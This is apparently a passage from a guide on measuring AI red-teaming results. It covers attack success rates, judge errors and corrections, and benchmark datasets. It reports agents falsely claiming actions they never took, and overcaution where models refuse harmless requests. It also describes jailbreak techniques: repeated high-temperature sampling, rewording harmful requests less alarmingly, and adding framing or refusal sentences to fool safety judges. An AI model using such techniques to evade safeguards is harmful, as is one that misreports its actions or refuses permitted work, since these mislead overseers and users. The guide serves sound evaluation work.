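Someone who calls a chatbot safer because of a test result is always predicting how it will respond to attacks outside the test. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the old one. A doctor who calls the new treatment better is, in the same way, making a prediction about future patients as well as describing the people in the trial.

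An attack success rate is therefore an estimate of the probability that attacks of a certain kind will succeed. To define that probability, a team has to specify what counts as success, which goals attackers have and how common each goal is, and what the attackers know and can do. Chouldechova and colleagues call this specification a probabilistic threat model. Many studies skip it and start with a list of prompts and a judge.

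Two attack success rates are worth comparing only if they estimate comparable probabilities. The paper's main example is an earlier study of Llama 2 that reported a 0.89 success rate for its own jailbreak method and 0.31 for a rival. With its own method, the study generated 392 responses to each harmful request, using 49 combinations of model settings and 8 responses per combination, and picked the most promising one. With the rival method, it generated only one response. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

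They then repeated part of the experiment to see what had produced the high rate. In the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the success rate for a single response stayed at about 0.2 under most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose with the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed, but they gave many otherwise hopeless requests a small chance on each response, which added up over repeated attempts.

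In another test, they sent the smaller Llama 2 chat model the same 160 requests 50 times each at a high temperature, without any jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88%, and most of the others scored below 60%. The researchers say this comparison isn't exact either, because the two studies used different judges. The result is still a good reason to include plain repetition as a baseline when testing a more elaborate attack.

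Finally, each test must measure its own probability accurately. Some of those 160 supposedly harmful requests were harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Complying would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one of ten requests in the "political activities" category. A high success rate on such a list doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Judges can also distort comparisons. In a worked example, two systems each fail half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on both, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

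For the same reason, a higher success rate for one type of harm is weak evidence that a model is more vulnerable to that harm than to another. If the requests about adult content are crude and those about hate speech are subtle, the difference in rates may reflect only how difficult the requests are.

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations:

- Define what the test is meant to measure, including the attackers and what counts as success.
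- Calculate rates that are comparable and that bear on the claim.
- Check that a system really would be misbehaving if it complied with each prompt.
- Report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method, and correct the rates if the errors differ.

A guide should also recommend logging every attempt with its prompt, settings, output and verdict. The researchers had to run new experiments because the existing records weren't detailed enough to recalculate the attack success rates.

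This position paper shows serious errors in well-known studies but doesn't estimate how common such errors are. Its experiments used Llama 2, which is several generations old, but its argument about repetition is arithmetic and applies to any model with variable output.

The shop can meet most of these conditions when it compares its assistant before and after a repair, because it controls the goals, attempts, settings and judge. Given NIST's experience with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it should report two rates for the repaired version, one for the old attacks and one for new attacks that testers wrote after seeing the repair. If only the first rate falls, the engineers have blocked some known attacks but may not have fixed the weakness.

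Chouldechova and colleagues also concede that a lot of red teaming doesn't need measurement. Testers often want an "existence proof", an example showing that a failure can happen, or look for problems nobody had thought of. When the shop's testers got four $90 refunds in one conversation, the shop didn't need a success rate to know that its $100 limit could be bypassed. A guide that required a number for every finding would push testers towards failures that are easy to count.

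### OWASP's metrics appendix

OWASP presents the metrics appendix of its 2025 guide as a core set that every organisation should start with and then adapt. It has nine headings: governance, adversarial attacks, knowledge, reasoning, robustness, alignment, bias, fairness and additional techniques. The list is a useful reminder that a product can fail in many ways, but some entries are much more helpful than others.

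The fairness measures are the most precise, because two people calculating them from the same records would get the same results. For example, statistical parity difference is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes, and disparate impact is the ratio of those rates. If the shop's assistant granted 80% of valid refund requests in standard English and 60% of those in non-standard English, the difference would be 20 percentage points and the ratio 0.75.

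Most of the other entries are topics to investigate. The only item under "reasoning" is to test the AI's limits and look for ways it might fail. Groundedness, meaning whether a source supports the answer, appears three times without a scale. The governance section lists measures of activity, such as tests completed each week and total tokens (pieces of text) processed. These figures may help a manager plan a budget, but they can rise without the product getting safer.

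The adversarial section, which matters most to a red team, has only two measures, attack success rate and detection rate. OWASP doesn't distinguish attempts from goals or ask for a confidence interval. The appendix has no measure of an attacker's effort or of legitimate requests that the system wrongly refuses. Another chapter lists coverage, time to detection and false positives but gives no formulas. According to NeuralTrust, the July draft of the 2026 manual added recall (the share of real cases that a detector catches) and the false-positive rate.

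OWASP also gives no thresholds, but says it will add guidance on them in future. Elsewhere in the guide, it tells organisations to agree on thresholds with their legal and risk teams and to trigger alerts when a metric crosses one. It doesn't explain to a beginner how to choose a threshold.

OWASP was probably right not to publish universal thresholds, because a 2% chance of a mild swear word might be acceptable when the same chance of revealing a stranger's address would not be. But a guide can explain how to set a threshold based on the potential harm and state what each measure is for.

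### Matching measures to decisions

A small team can't track everything in OWASP's appendix, and doesn't need to. It can begin with the decisions it has to make.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| ASR@1 | Share of goals achieved on a single attempt | Whether a new version is safer than the last |
| ASR@k | Share of goals achieved at least once in k attempts | Whether to expose the product to persistent strangers, and how many attempts to allow them |
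| Effort to first success | Attempts, hours or money spent before an attack works | Whether the attack would pay, and whether to make it more expensive |
| Coverage | Planned combinations of risk and route that testers tried ÷ all planned combinations | Whether to launch or continue testing |
| Detection rate and time to detection | Attacks that raised an alert ÷ all attacks, and the delay before the alert | Whether the product can run without constant supervision |
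| False-positive rate | Harmless interactions that raised an alert ÷ all harmless interactions | Whether staff can keep up with the alerts |
| Wrongful refusal rate | Legitimate requests refused ÷ all legitimate requests | Whether to keep, loosen or remove a guardrail |
| Harm caused | Money lost, records exposed or people affected | What to fix first, and how low the success rate has to be |

The effort an attack takes is often easier to act on than its success rate. If an attack succeeds in 20% of conversations, a fraudster needs five conversations on average to get a forbidden refund from the shop's assistant. At ten minutes each, that is 50 minutes of work for up to $100, so the fraud pays. Measuring the effort before and after a repair shows whether it still does.

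The number of attempts alone can be a poor guide to the time and money an attack takes. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, random letter changes needed 484 attempts per request to achieve 95% of the goals. That many attempts would take a person days, but a program can make them cheaply, so testers should record time and money as well. They should also keep the goals that nobody achieved in the results, with an entry such as "more than 100 attempts", because averaging only the successes makes the product look easier to attack than it is.

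A team measures coverage so that it doesn't mistake an untested area for a safe one. If the shop lists 18 sensible combinations of a risk and a route, such as an address leaked through the order search, and its testers try 14, coverage is 78%. The percentage doesn't measure how hard the testers tried, so the report also needs the number of attempts for each combination.

Detection matters because a successful attack can still do little damage if someone stops it in time. OWASP says that if injection attempts fail to trigger the appropriate alerts, the red team should report this as a crucial finding. But a high detection rate can be misleading when attacks are rare. Suppose the shop has 10,000 conversations a day, of which 10 are attacks, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Staff will get about 110 alerts a day, fewer than 10 of them real, and may soon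 stop reading them. The shop should check both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate before it relies on the detector.

After a repair, the shop's testers submit honest refund requests to measure the wrongful refusal rate. If a tighter filter cuts successful fraud from 20% to 5% but turns away 30 of 200 honest customers, the owner has to decide whether the reduction in fraud justifies the refusals. The attack success rate alone would not show those refusals.

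Harm is the hardest of these to estimate, but a rough figure is enough to set a threshold. Suppose the shop expects fraudsters to hold 200 long conversations a month, each seeking a $90 refund. At a success rate of 20%, it would lose $3,600 a month. If the owner is willing to lose $500 a month, the success rate has to be below 2.8%. To show that with 95% confidence, the testers would need 107 independent conversations with no forbidden refunds. Repeating the original 20 conversations after the repair would not be enough, even if every attack failed.

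## Judging whether an attack succeeded

The shop can count forbidden refunds from its payment records, but most failures leave no such record. If the assistant hints at another customer's address, a judge has to check the reply and decide whether the attack worked. The judge may be a person, a list of keywords, a trained classifier or another language model, and its mistakes affect the measured attack success rate.

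### What counts as success

Two judges can disagree without either making a mistake, because they may follow different rules. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, describe a range of such rules. Under the loosest, an attack succeeds if the model doesn't refuse, even if its answer is wrong. Under the strictest, the answer must be correct and complete enough to enable the harm. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compares six automated judges that differ in this way. For example, JailbreakRadar counts indirect or incomplete help as a success, while JailMeter requires a fairly complete answer.

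The shop needs both kinds of rule. A forbidden refund counts only if money leaves the account, but even a street name is a leak if it belongs to another customer. Three replies show why the testers should settle this before they start:

- Partial answer: asked for a stranger's address, the assistant gives the street but not the house number.
- Confident but useless answer: the assistant announces that it has paid a forbidden refund, but it never contacted the refund service.
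- Leaky refusal: the assistant says it can't discuss another customer's order, then mentions the delivery address while explaining why.

### Five kinds of judge

| Judge | Partial answer | Confident but useless answer | Leaky refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule that looks for a refusal phrase at the start | Success | Success, wrongly | Failure, wrongly |
| Classifier trained on labelled replies | Depends on the labels in its training data | Probably success, because it sees only the text | Usually success |
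| Language model with written instructions | Varies with the model and the instructions | Probably success, for the same reason | Often failure, wrongly |
| Human rater | Depends on the written rule | Failure, if the rater has the records or the expertise | Usually success, if the rater reads to the end |
| Direct check of records or planted data | Success only if the check looks for fragments | Failure | Success, if the planted address appears |

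Keyword rules take little compute and give the same result every time, but they test a reply's phrasing more than its content. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for an advertisement that would persuade children to eat laundry detergent. The model warned parents about the danger instead, but a keyword rule counted this as a successful attack because the reply didn't open with a refusal phrase. In the paper's tests, the rule also counted every incoherent reply as a success.

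A trained classifier learns from replies that people have labelled. The HarmBench classifier, for example, takes a description of a harmful behaviour and a model's reply, and predicts whether the reply is an instance of that behaviour.

Language-model judges are more flexible, since a team can change the rule by rewriting the instructions. The simplest judges answer one yes-or-no question. StrongREJECT first checks whether the model refused and, if it didn't, rates how specific and convincing the reply is. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. In Mu's comparison on 730 labelled replies, these two agreed with human labels better than the single-question judges did. On one of the two datasets, JADES matched the human labels 92.3% of the time and counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. StrongREJECT can miss leaky refusals, because any reply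 it classifies as a refusal scores zero regardless of what else the reply contains.

These judges differ widely on partial answers. Davis and colleagues tested a yes-or-no judge on incomplete replies that people had counted as harmful. It missed about a quarter of them when it ran on Google's Gemma 4 and about four fifths when it ran on Alibaba's Qwen 3.5.

Confident but useless answers are harder still to judge. Wu and colleagues collected 154 replies from models that gave deliberately wrong help instead of refusing. Five judging methods, including StrongREJECT and JADES, counted between 57% and 96% of them as successful attacks. Letting a simple judge search the web barely helped. Their own method, which checks each step of a reply against web sources, still counted 42% as successful. Nobody confirmed that every reply was wrong, so some of those verdicts may have been right. But JADES accepted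 79% despite coming first in Mu's comparison, which suggests that a method can agree with human raters and still fail to detect whether instructions work.

Human raters aren't a perfect standard either. Two of the eleven answers the shop's customer-service employee marked wrong were right. A rater without a chemistry degree can't tell a working synthesis from a fake one.

Direct checks avoid most of this when the attacker wants the agent to take an action. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) calculates attack success and money lost from an agent's tool logs, and separately counts the times an agent claims to have done something it never did. Without such checks, automated judges can count failed attacks as successes. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) had humans audit two automated judges and found agreement of 94% and 98%. In every disagreement,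 the judge had declared a success although the required effect never occurred.

A direct check can also detect some leaks. The shop's testers can give a made-up customer an unusual address and search every reply for it, including the street name alone. For everything else, they can combine methods. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phone apps, first inspects the final state of the phone and sends only unclear runs to a language model. The model's verdict matched a human expert's on 70 of 76 such runs.

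### How a good judge can triple the rate

Three measures describe a judge's errors:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of truly successful attacks that the judge counts as successes.
- Specificity is the share of truly failed attacks that it counts as failures.
- Precision is the share of the successes it reports that are real.

The shop's employee had a precision of 9 in 11, or 82%. Nobody reread the other 289 answers, so the employee's sensitivity is unknown.

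Suppose a team runs 2,000 attacks and 100 of them (5%) succeed. Its judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, so it correctly labels 95 of the successes and mislabels 190 of the 1,900 failures as successes. The team reports 285 successes, a rate of about 14% instead of 5%. Precision is only 33% because failures far outnumber successes.

Overall accuracy is misleading here. This judge is right about 90% of the time, but a judge that called every attack a failure would be right 95% of the time without identifying any successful attacks.

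Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. If a team counts a goal as achieved when the judge labels any of 15 attempts successful, a judge with 90% specificity will lead the team to wrongly count 79% of the goals that no attempt achieved, assuming the judge's errors are independent. This can make a persistent attack appear stronger than it is.

### Recovering the true rate

If a team knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can undo the distortion on average. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

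True rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.1425 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.0425 ÷ 0.85, or 5%. The judge would report a 10% success rate even if no attack worked, so the formula first subtracts those false alarms. It then divides by 0.85 because each extra percentage point of real success raises the reported rate by only 0.85 points.

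The correction can fail in several ways, the most common probably being a shortage of human labels. A team has to estimate the two error rates from replies that people have labelled. If it estimates the 90% specificity from 100 failed attacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 94%. Putting those values into the formula gives a true rate anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. Narrowing that range to within two points of 5% would take about 1,100 labelled failures. When successes are rare, most of the labelled replies should be failures. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels suggests eight or nine failures for every success in this example.

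The formula is unstable when the judge is weak. Its divisor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is zero for a judge that guesses at random and close to zero for one that does only slightly better. Dividing by a number close to zero magnifies small errors.

The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the labelled sample and in the test. This assumption can fail when a team borrows error rates measured on another model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' answers to exam questions with known answers. In biology, one judge's divisor was 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. In that subject, a comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. Attack results are at least as exposed to this problem, because different attacks and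 targets produce very different text.

A team can avoid the formula by labeling a random sample of its own results, including both replies the judge called successes and replies it called failures. The team then estimates the real successes in each group and adds them. In the example, the judge flags 14.25% of attacks as successes and a third of those are real, which gives 4.75%. About 0.3% of the remaining 85.75% are missed successes, which adds 0.25 points, for a total of 5%.

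With 100 labels from the flagged group and 300 from the rest, the team could estimate that the true rate is between roughly 3.5% and 7%. Each rater would need about seven hours at a minute per reply.

### A classifier and three model judges on the same answers

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested the HarmBench classifier and three general-purpose language models on 596 replies from HarmBench's own validation data for that classifier. Three people had labelled each reply, and by majority vote about 45% were harmful. The last column below is calculated from Gao's figures.

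| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The classifier counted too many successes and the language models missed many, so a developer could cut its published rate from 53% to 3% by changing the judge. Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This works for the classifier, whose rate falls from 53% to 44%. It doesn't work for a judge that misses most successes, because it removes false positives without adding the missed successes. Precision also changes with the share of attacks that succeed. The judge in the worked example has a precision of 33% when 5% of attacks succeed, but about 90% when half do.

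Gao then attacked the judges by adding harmless framing around the harmful text, which was left unchanged. At least one kind of framing reversed between 57% and 100% of the language models' correct "success" verdicts. A refusal sentence at the start alone reversed 39% to 88% of them. The same framings reversed only 3.4% of the classifier's correct verdicts, but an attack that used the classifier's internal calculations defeated it in 21 of 30 cases. Two people checked 80 of the replies whose verdicts had been reversed and, after settling five disagreements, judged all 80 still harmful. In two of those disagreements, the refusal sentence had also misled one of the checkers.

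Some of these figures rest on small samples. Qwen2.5-3B had identified only 16 real successes that could then be attacked. Gao also gave the language models a single, untuned set of instructions, so better wording might have raised their recall.

### The coin-flip result

Gao recommends classifiers over language-model judges, but Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) found in *A Coin Flip for Safety* that trained judges can also do badly. They used five attack methods to put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They then used a version of StrongREJECT to select the replies that appeared successful, and people rated 6,642 of those for harm on a five-point scale. A rating of three or more counted as harmful, even if the instructions in the reply would not have worked.

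People rated only 1,437 of the flagged replies, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups.) The researchers then tested four other judges, including the HarmBench classifier and Meta's Llama Guard 3, on 2,746 of the replies. Half of these were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the attackers asked directly for the harmful content, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% from the larger Gemma model. Changing the score threshold for counting an attack as successful made little difference.

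The errors changed which attack looked most successful. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each request, had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for precision and the lowest afterwards.

Averaging the four judges' scores didn't produce a clear match with the human ratings. Averaging helps when judges make unrelated mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 30% of the time, their majority vote would be wrong 22% of the time if their errors were independent, but still 30% if they were all wrong on the same replies. These four judges often misjudged the same replies. On replies that the other three had all misjudged, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

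"Coin flip" fits these difficult replies better than it fits judges in general. The study excluded every reply that StrongREJECT had classed as a failure. That removed the plain refusals, which any judge gets right, and it means the study can't show how many real successes StrongREJECT missed. On a different sample of 97 replies, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 agreed with two human raters 94.8% of the time. A judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it is judging, so a figure from its developer's test set is weak evidence of how it will perform on a new attack.

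### Whether newer judges are better

Both studies tested judges that mostly date from 2024, and the language models Gao tested were small even by that year's standards. Larger and newer models do better, but not well enough for a team to skip its own check.

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight language models the same 900 replies and the same instructions. The share they labelled as complying with the harmful request ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Three small models caused most of the spread by labelling harmful answers inside a story or a historical account as "evasive". On a second set of 900, one of these models found no harmful answers, yet it agreed with the study's reference judge 78% of the time because most replies were obvious refusals. The five larger or more recent judges, which included Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, still differed by a factor of two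 on the first set. On a sample of that set, human raters judged 27% of replies harmful, compared with 16.5% for Gemini.

A judge isn't reliable just because it was released recently. Davis and colleagues used small models from 2026 as judges and got success rates of 6% and 88% for the same attack method. Part of that gap may come from the attack itself, because they reran it with each judge. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two recent safety classifiers gave success rates about 30% apart on the same models.

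*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) provides the strongest recent check of a working evaluation system. It compared the combined verdict of three automated evaluators with human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts, and the two agreed on 89% of them. The evaluators counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but they missed 23.6% of successful attacks overall and 33% of those in biology. With the overall error rates, a reported attack success rate of 20% would be corrected to about 24%. The human labellers were red teamers without expertise in biology or chemistry, so they may also have missed some successful attacks.

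Judges of agents can also change their verdicts when a safety policy is reworded without changing its meaning. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this by asking four recent models to judge the same behaviour again under reworded policies. Some rewordings changed up to 9.1% of the verdicts, beyond the changes that appeared when a model repeated the task. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such extra changes, which is a good reason to use a strong model where a team can afford one.

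### A minimum check

A team with only a few hundred replies should have people read them all, as the shop did. A guide should require anyone who relies on an automated judge to do the following:

1. Write down what counts as success before testing, with a ruling on partial answers, useless answers and leaky refusals.
2. Use direct checks wherever success leaves a record, and send only the remaining cases to the judge.
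3. Draw a random sample from the results of this test, including replies that the judge called failures. A hundred apparent successes and 300 apparent failures are a reasonable start. Sample each target and attack method separately if the report will compare them.
4. Have two people label the sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, and a third settle disagreements. At least one needs enough expertise to recognise a useless answer.
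5. Calculate precision, sensitivity and specificity, weighting the sample back to the full results.
6. Count how often the judge used each label. Bin Safi recommends this because it costs nothing and reveals a judge that almost never reports success.
7. Add harmless framing to some confirmed successes, reword the instructions without changing their meaning, and record how many verdicts change.
8. Publish the raw and corrected rates with their ranges, along with the judge's exact version and instructions. If the corrected range is too wide to support a decision, label more replies or report only the cases that people confirmed.
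9. Repeat the check whenever the target, attack method, judge or success rule changes.

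## Benchmarks, datasets and prompt banks

The shop's testers sent its assistant 300 rewordings of common questions about returns and found nine wrong answers. The shop should keep those questions, but how it does so depends on what it will use them for.

### One question, kept three ways

One question might be: "My kettle stopped working after 40 days. Can I get my money back?" If the shop allows 60 days for faulty goods, the right answer is yes.

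In a dataset, the question is a line in a file with the label "yes, within 60 days" beside it. Someone has to check the label and update it if the policy changes. The file doesn't specify how to use the question.

To turn the file into a benchmark, the shop also keeps the other 299 questions, a copy of the policy documents, the model's settings, the number of attempts and the scoring rule the same for every run. A change in the score then comes from the assistant or from chance. If the shop cuts the limit to 30 days, the right answer becomes no, so the benchmark needs a new edition. The shop then has to rerun the old assistant on that edition before comparing its score with the new assistant's.

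In a prompt bank, testers vary the question. For example, they might say the kettle was a gift, write the customer's messages in Turkish, or mention the 40 days only in the fourth message. Once the assistant has answered the original correctly for a year, testers may run it less often and spend the time on variants that still fail. Because they keep replacing easy prompts with hard ones, the bank's overall failure rate is a poor measure of whether the assistant is improving. A team can store everything in one place, as long as the benchmark is a locked copy.

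### What to record about each prompt

A prompt is hard to reuse without a record of its history. For most purposes, nine fields are enough for this record, and the table shows an invented entry for the kettle question.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get a correct answer about returning a faulty item |
| Risk | Misstated returns policy |
| Route of input | Chat window |
| Language | English |
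| Expected safe behaviour | Says yes, gives the 60-day limit and offers to start the refund |
| Source | Customer's email, reworded, with consent and without the name |
| Licence | The shop's own text, for internal use only |
| Date | Added 3 November 2026; answer last checked 1 December 2026 |
| Results so far | Version 14: wrong in 3 of 10 runs. Version 15: right in 10 of 10 |

The expected behaviour needs the most thought. If a customer asks for a stranger's address, "refuse" is too vague, because the assistant can refuse and still leak the address. A better entry is "Declines, gives no part of the address and offers to show the customer's own orders." The route by which a prompt reaches the assistant also matters, because the same attack can fail when a customer types it and work when the assistant finds it in a product review.

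People often overlook a dataset's licence. In the appendix to its 2025 guide, OWASP labels all six of its recommended datasets "Opensource", a term that covers many licences with different conditions. A company that wants to copy prompts into its own bank needs to know the terms of each dataset's licence.

### The six datasets in OWASP's 2025 appendix

OWASP chose the six to test for behaviour such as hatred, abuse, profanity, bias and stereotyping. None was designed to test for refund fraud or leaked orders.

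| Entry | What it is | Main limit for a product tester now |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 harmful requests, some of them written by language models | Many near-duplicates and unnaturally blunt wording |
| BBQ | Questions that show whether a model relies on social stereotypes | Covers answers to set questions, not decisions such as refunds |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | Conversations in which people try to make a chatbot say something offensive | Covers offensive replies, not harmful actions |
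| HarmBench | Harmful requests with a classifier to judge the replies | Fewer duplicates than AdvBench, but similar wording |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart | Small, and shares material with HarmBench |
| HAP | A paper on models that detect hate, abuse and profanity | Not a set of test prompts |

Even the size of these datasets can be unclear. *TwinBreak* (2025), a paper on jailbreaks, describes HarmBench as 200 prompts, while *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* puts it at about 2,400 test cases. The two figures probably cover different parts of HarmBench, so a team that reports a HarmBench result should name the version and subset.

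AdvBench and HarmBench have had the closest scrutiny. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured the similarity between every pair of prompts in each dataset, with 1 meaning identical. More than 45% of AdvBench's prompts had a near-copy at a similarity of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, 16% at 0.85, although the matching maths sample had only 3.5%. A model that refuses one request will probably refuse its near-copies too, so duplicates can make it look safe against many requests when it has only learned to refuse a few.

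The wording is also unrealistic. Many requests are worded with obvious criminal intent, which few real attackers would do. Golchin and Wetter used a language model to reword the requests in less alarming terms without changing their aim. Across ten models, the average attack success rate rose from about 4% to 88% on AdvBench and from 11% to 79% on HarmBench.

This is strong evidence that a low score on the original prompts doesn't show that a model is safe. The size of the jump is harder to interpret, because some rewordings changed more than the tone by moving the request into an imaginary setting such as a game, and because a language model judged whether the replies would be of practical use. Both researchers work for Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing AI and so has a commercial interest in showing that free datasets are inadequate.

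Researchers still use the old datasets heavily. By February 2026, more than 5,700 papers had cited AdvBench, HarmBench or their main derivatives. Reusing the same prompts makes results easier to compare with earlier work, and HarmBench's human-labelled replies remain useful for checking automated judges. For a product team, the datasets are now mainly a quick first check. Passing AdvBench is weak evidence that a model is safe, though a failure is worth investigating.

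### Requests that only sound dangerous

A model that reacts to alarming words can refuse a harmless question because it contains the word "kill", or help with a harmful one because the user asks politely. JailbreakBench includes harmless requests on topics similar to those of its harmful ones, which help testers catch the first mistake. Testers can check for both mistakes by varying a request's aim and wording separately.

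| | Alarming wording | Ordinary wording |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant should help | A customer asks how to kill the power before cleaning a kettle | A customer asks about returning a faulty kettle |
| The assistant should decline | A customer admits that a refund claim is a lie | A customer asks for a neighbour's delivery address, supposedly to do the neighbour a favour |

An assistant that judges requests by their vocabulary will refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words and answer harmful ones that are phrased innocuously. The prompt bank needs harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, because most ordinary questions, such as when the shop opens, are too easy to reveal needless refusals.

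A benchmark of only harmful requests can reveal when a model refuses too little, but not when it refuses too much. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a benchmark of requests to evade biological screening. With the outer filters switched off, an early variant of OpenAI's model rarely refused them. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings four days after it got access, and OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every request. The benchmark had exposed a serious gap in one layer of protection, but a model that refused every biology question would also get a perfect score. Testers therefore need harmless biology questions to check whether a fix makes the model refuse those too. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, handled unsafe requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones.

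### What came after the 2025 list

The most ambitious successor to these datasets is AILuminate, a family of benchmarks from MLCommons, an industry consortium. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 as the first comprehensive industry-standard benchmark for the risk and reliability of AI products. A group of evaluation models scores the replies, and each system gets an overall grade and a grade for each type of hazard. English and French versions are available, and MLCommons is working on Chinese and Hindi.

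MLCommons has also released a draft jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, which keeps the same hazards but adds attacks that use text alone or text with an image. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduces the benchmark's main measure, the "Resilience Gap", which is the difference between a system's safety in normal conditions and its safety under attack. For example, a system that gives safe replies to 95% of plain prompts and 80% of attacks has a gap of 15 points. A system that drops from 60% to 55% has a gap of only 5 points but is less safe in both conditions, so a buyer needs to see both scores as well as the gap.

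MLCommons graded 39 systems with its draft benchmark. None received the top grade for ordinary safety, and none scored better than "Good" under attack. MLCommons withheld the systems' names, so buyers can't use the results to choose one. The draft uses only single-message prompts in English, and MLCommons warns that the automated judges make too many errors for high-stakes decisions. Version 1.0 was due in the first quarter of 2026, but the website still listed the draft in June.

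Other recent tests depend less on a fixed public list of prompts. OpenAI draws difficult requests from real use and from human red teamers, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for fixed jailbreak prompts and multi-turn attacks. FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models by this amount, for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks.

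These are better tests of a model than AdvBench, but they don't include a file that a small team could download and adapt, so the shop would still have to write its own questions about kettles.

### How dataset makers decide what counts as harm

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* shows how personal the choice of prompts can be. Of the 22 people interviewed, 12 had created datasets and 10 had reused existing ones. All had backgrounds in computer science, 15 were PhD students, and none had worked on red teaming with an expert from another field.

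People who reused a dataset usually also adopted its definition of harm. One participant scored replies with a classifier from the Bot Adversarial Dialogue work and acknowledged that they had "inherited" its definition of toxicity. People made further judgements when choosing samples. One took mostly requests about illegal acts from AdvBench because they considered fake news about celebrities less severe. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because they disagreed with the labels.

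Participants who built their own datasets had more freedom, but their standards were no firmer. One team wrote prompts about stigmas and kept those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the US. Two other participants collected conversations with chatbots. One set 22 risk categories beforehand, while the other sorted users' behavior into six categories afterwards. Setting categories beforehand makes a test easier to plan. Drawing them from the conversations can capture surprises that fixed categories may miss, but the categories then depend more on who does the sorting.

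Twenty of the 22 participants saw red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. They therefore judged quality mainly by attack success rate, how much of that space a dataset covers and how varied its prompts are. Several warned that a dataset can look broad but be repetitive. The public dataset BeaverTails lists more than 100 harmful actions, but one participant found that most were rewordings of the same few.

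Most participants neglected the users and the setting. Few asked whether a reply would be worse for a child or an older person, and 19 of the 22 tested only single messages, not long conversations. Setting and language can both change the verdict. One participant tried to label prompts about cannabis, which the law treated differently at home and abroad. When asked whether long phone use harms eyesight, one model was harsh and sarcastic in English but dismissed the worry in Chinese.

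The study found its participants through public datasets and papers, and excluded work on security exploits. Company teams that test agents may work differently, but if they start from the same public datasets, their tests will have the same gaps. The nine fields above record the route and the language but not the user, so a team whose product serves children or patients should add a tenth field describing the user.

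### A coverage table with 144 cells

A coverage table helps a team notice what its prompt bank lacks. The shop could list six risks: a forbidden refund, a leaked address, a misstated policy, a malicious link, an abusive reply and the refusal of a valid request. Text can reach the assistant by four routes: the chat window, product reviews, policy documents and order records, which include customers' notes to the courier. If the shop sells in English, Spanish and Turkish, and tests both single messages and long conversations, the table has 6 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 144 cells.

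Five prompts per cell make 720 prompts, and trying each one ten times makes 7,200 runs. Software can send them, but half are long conversations of a dozen messages each, which add up to 43,200 messages. Spending one minute reading each result would take 120 hours, three quarters of the time the shop's two testers have for the whole exercise.

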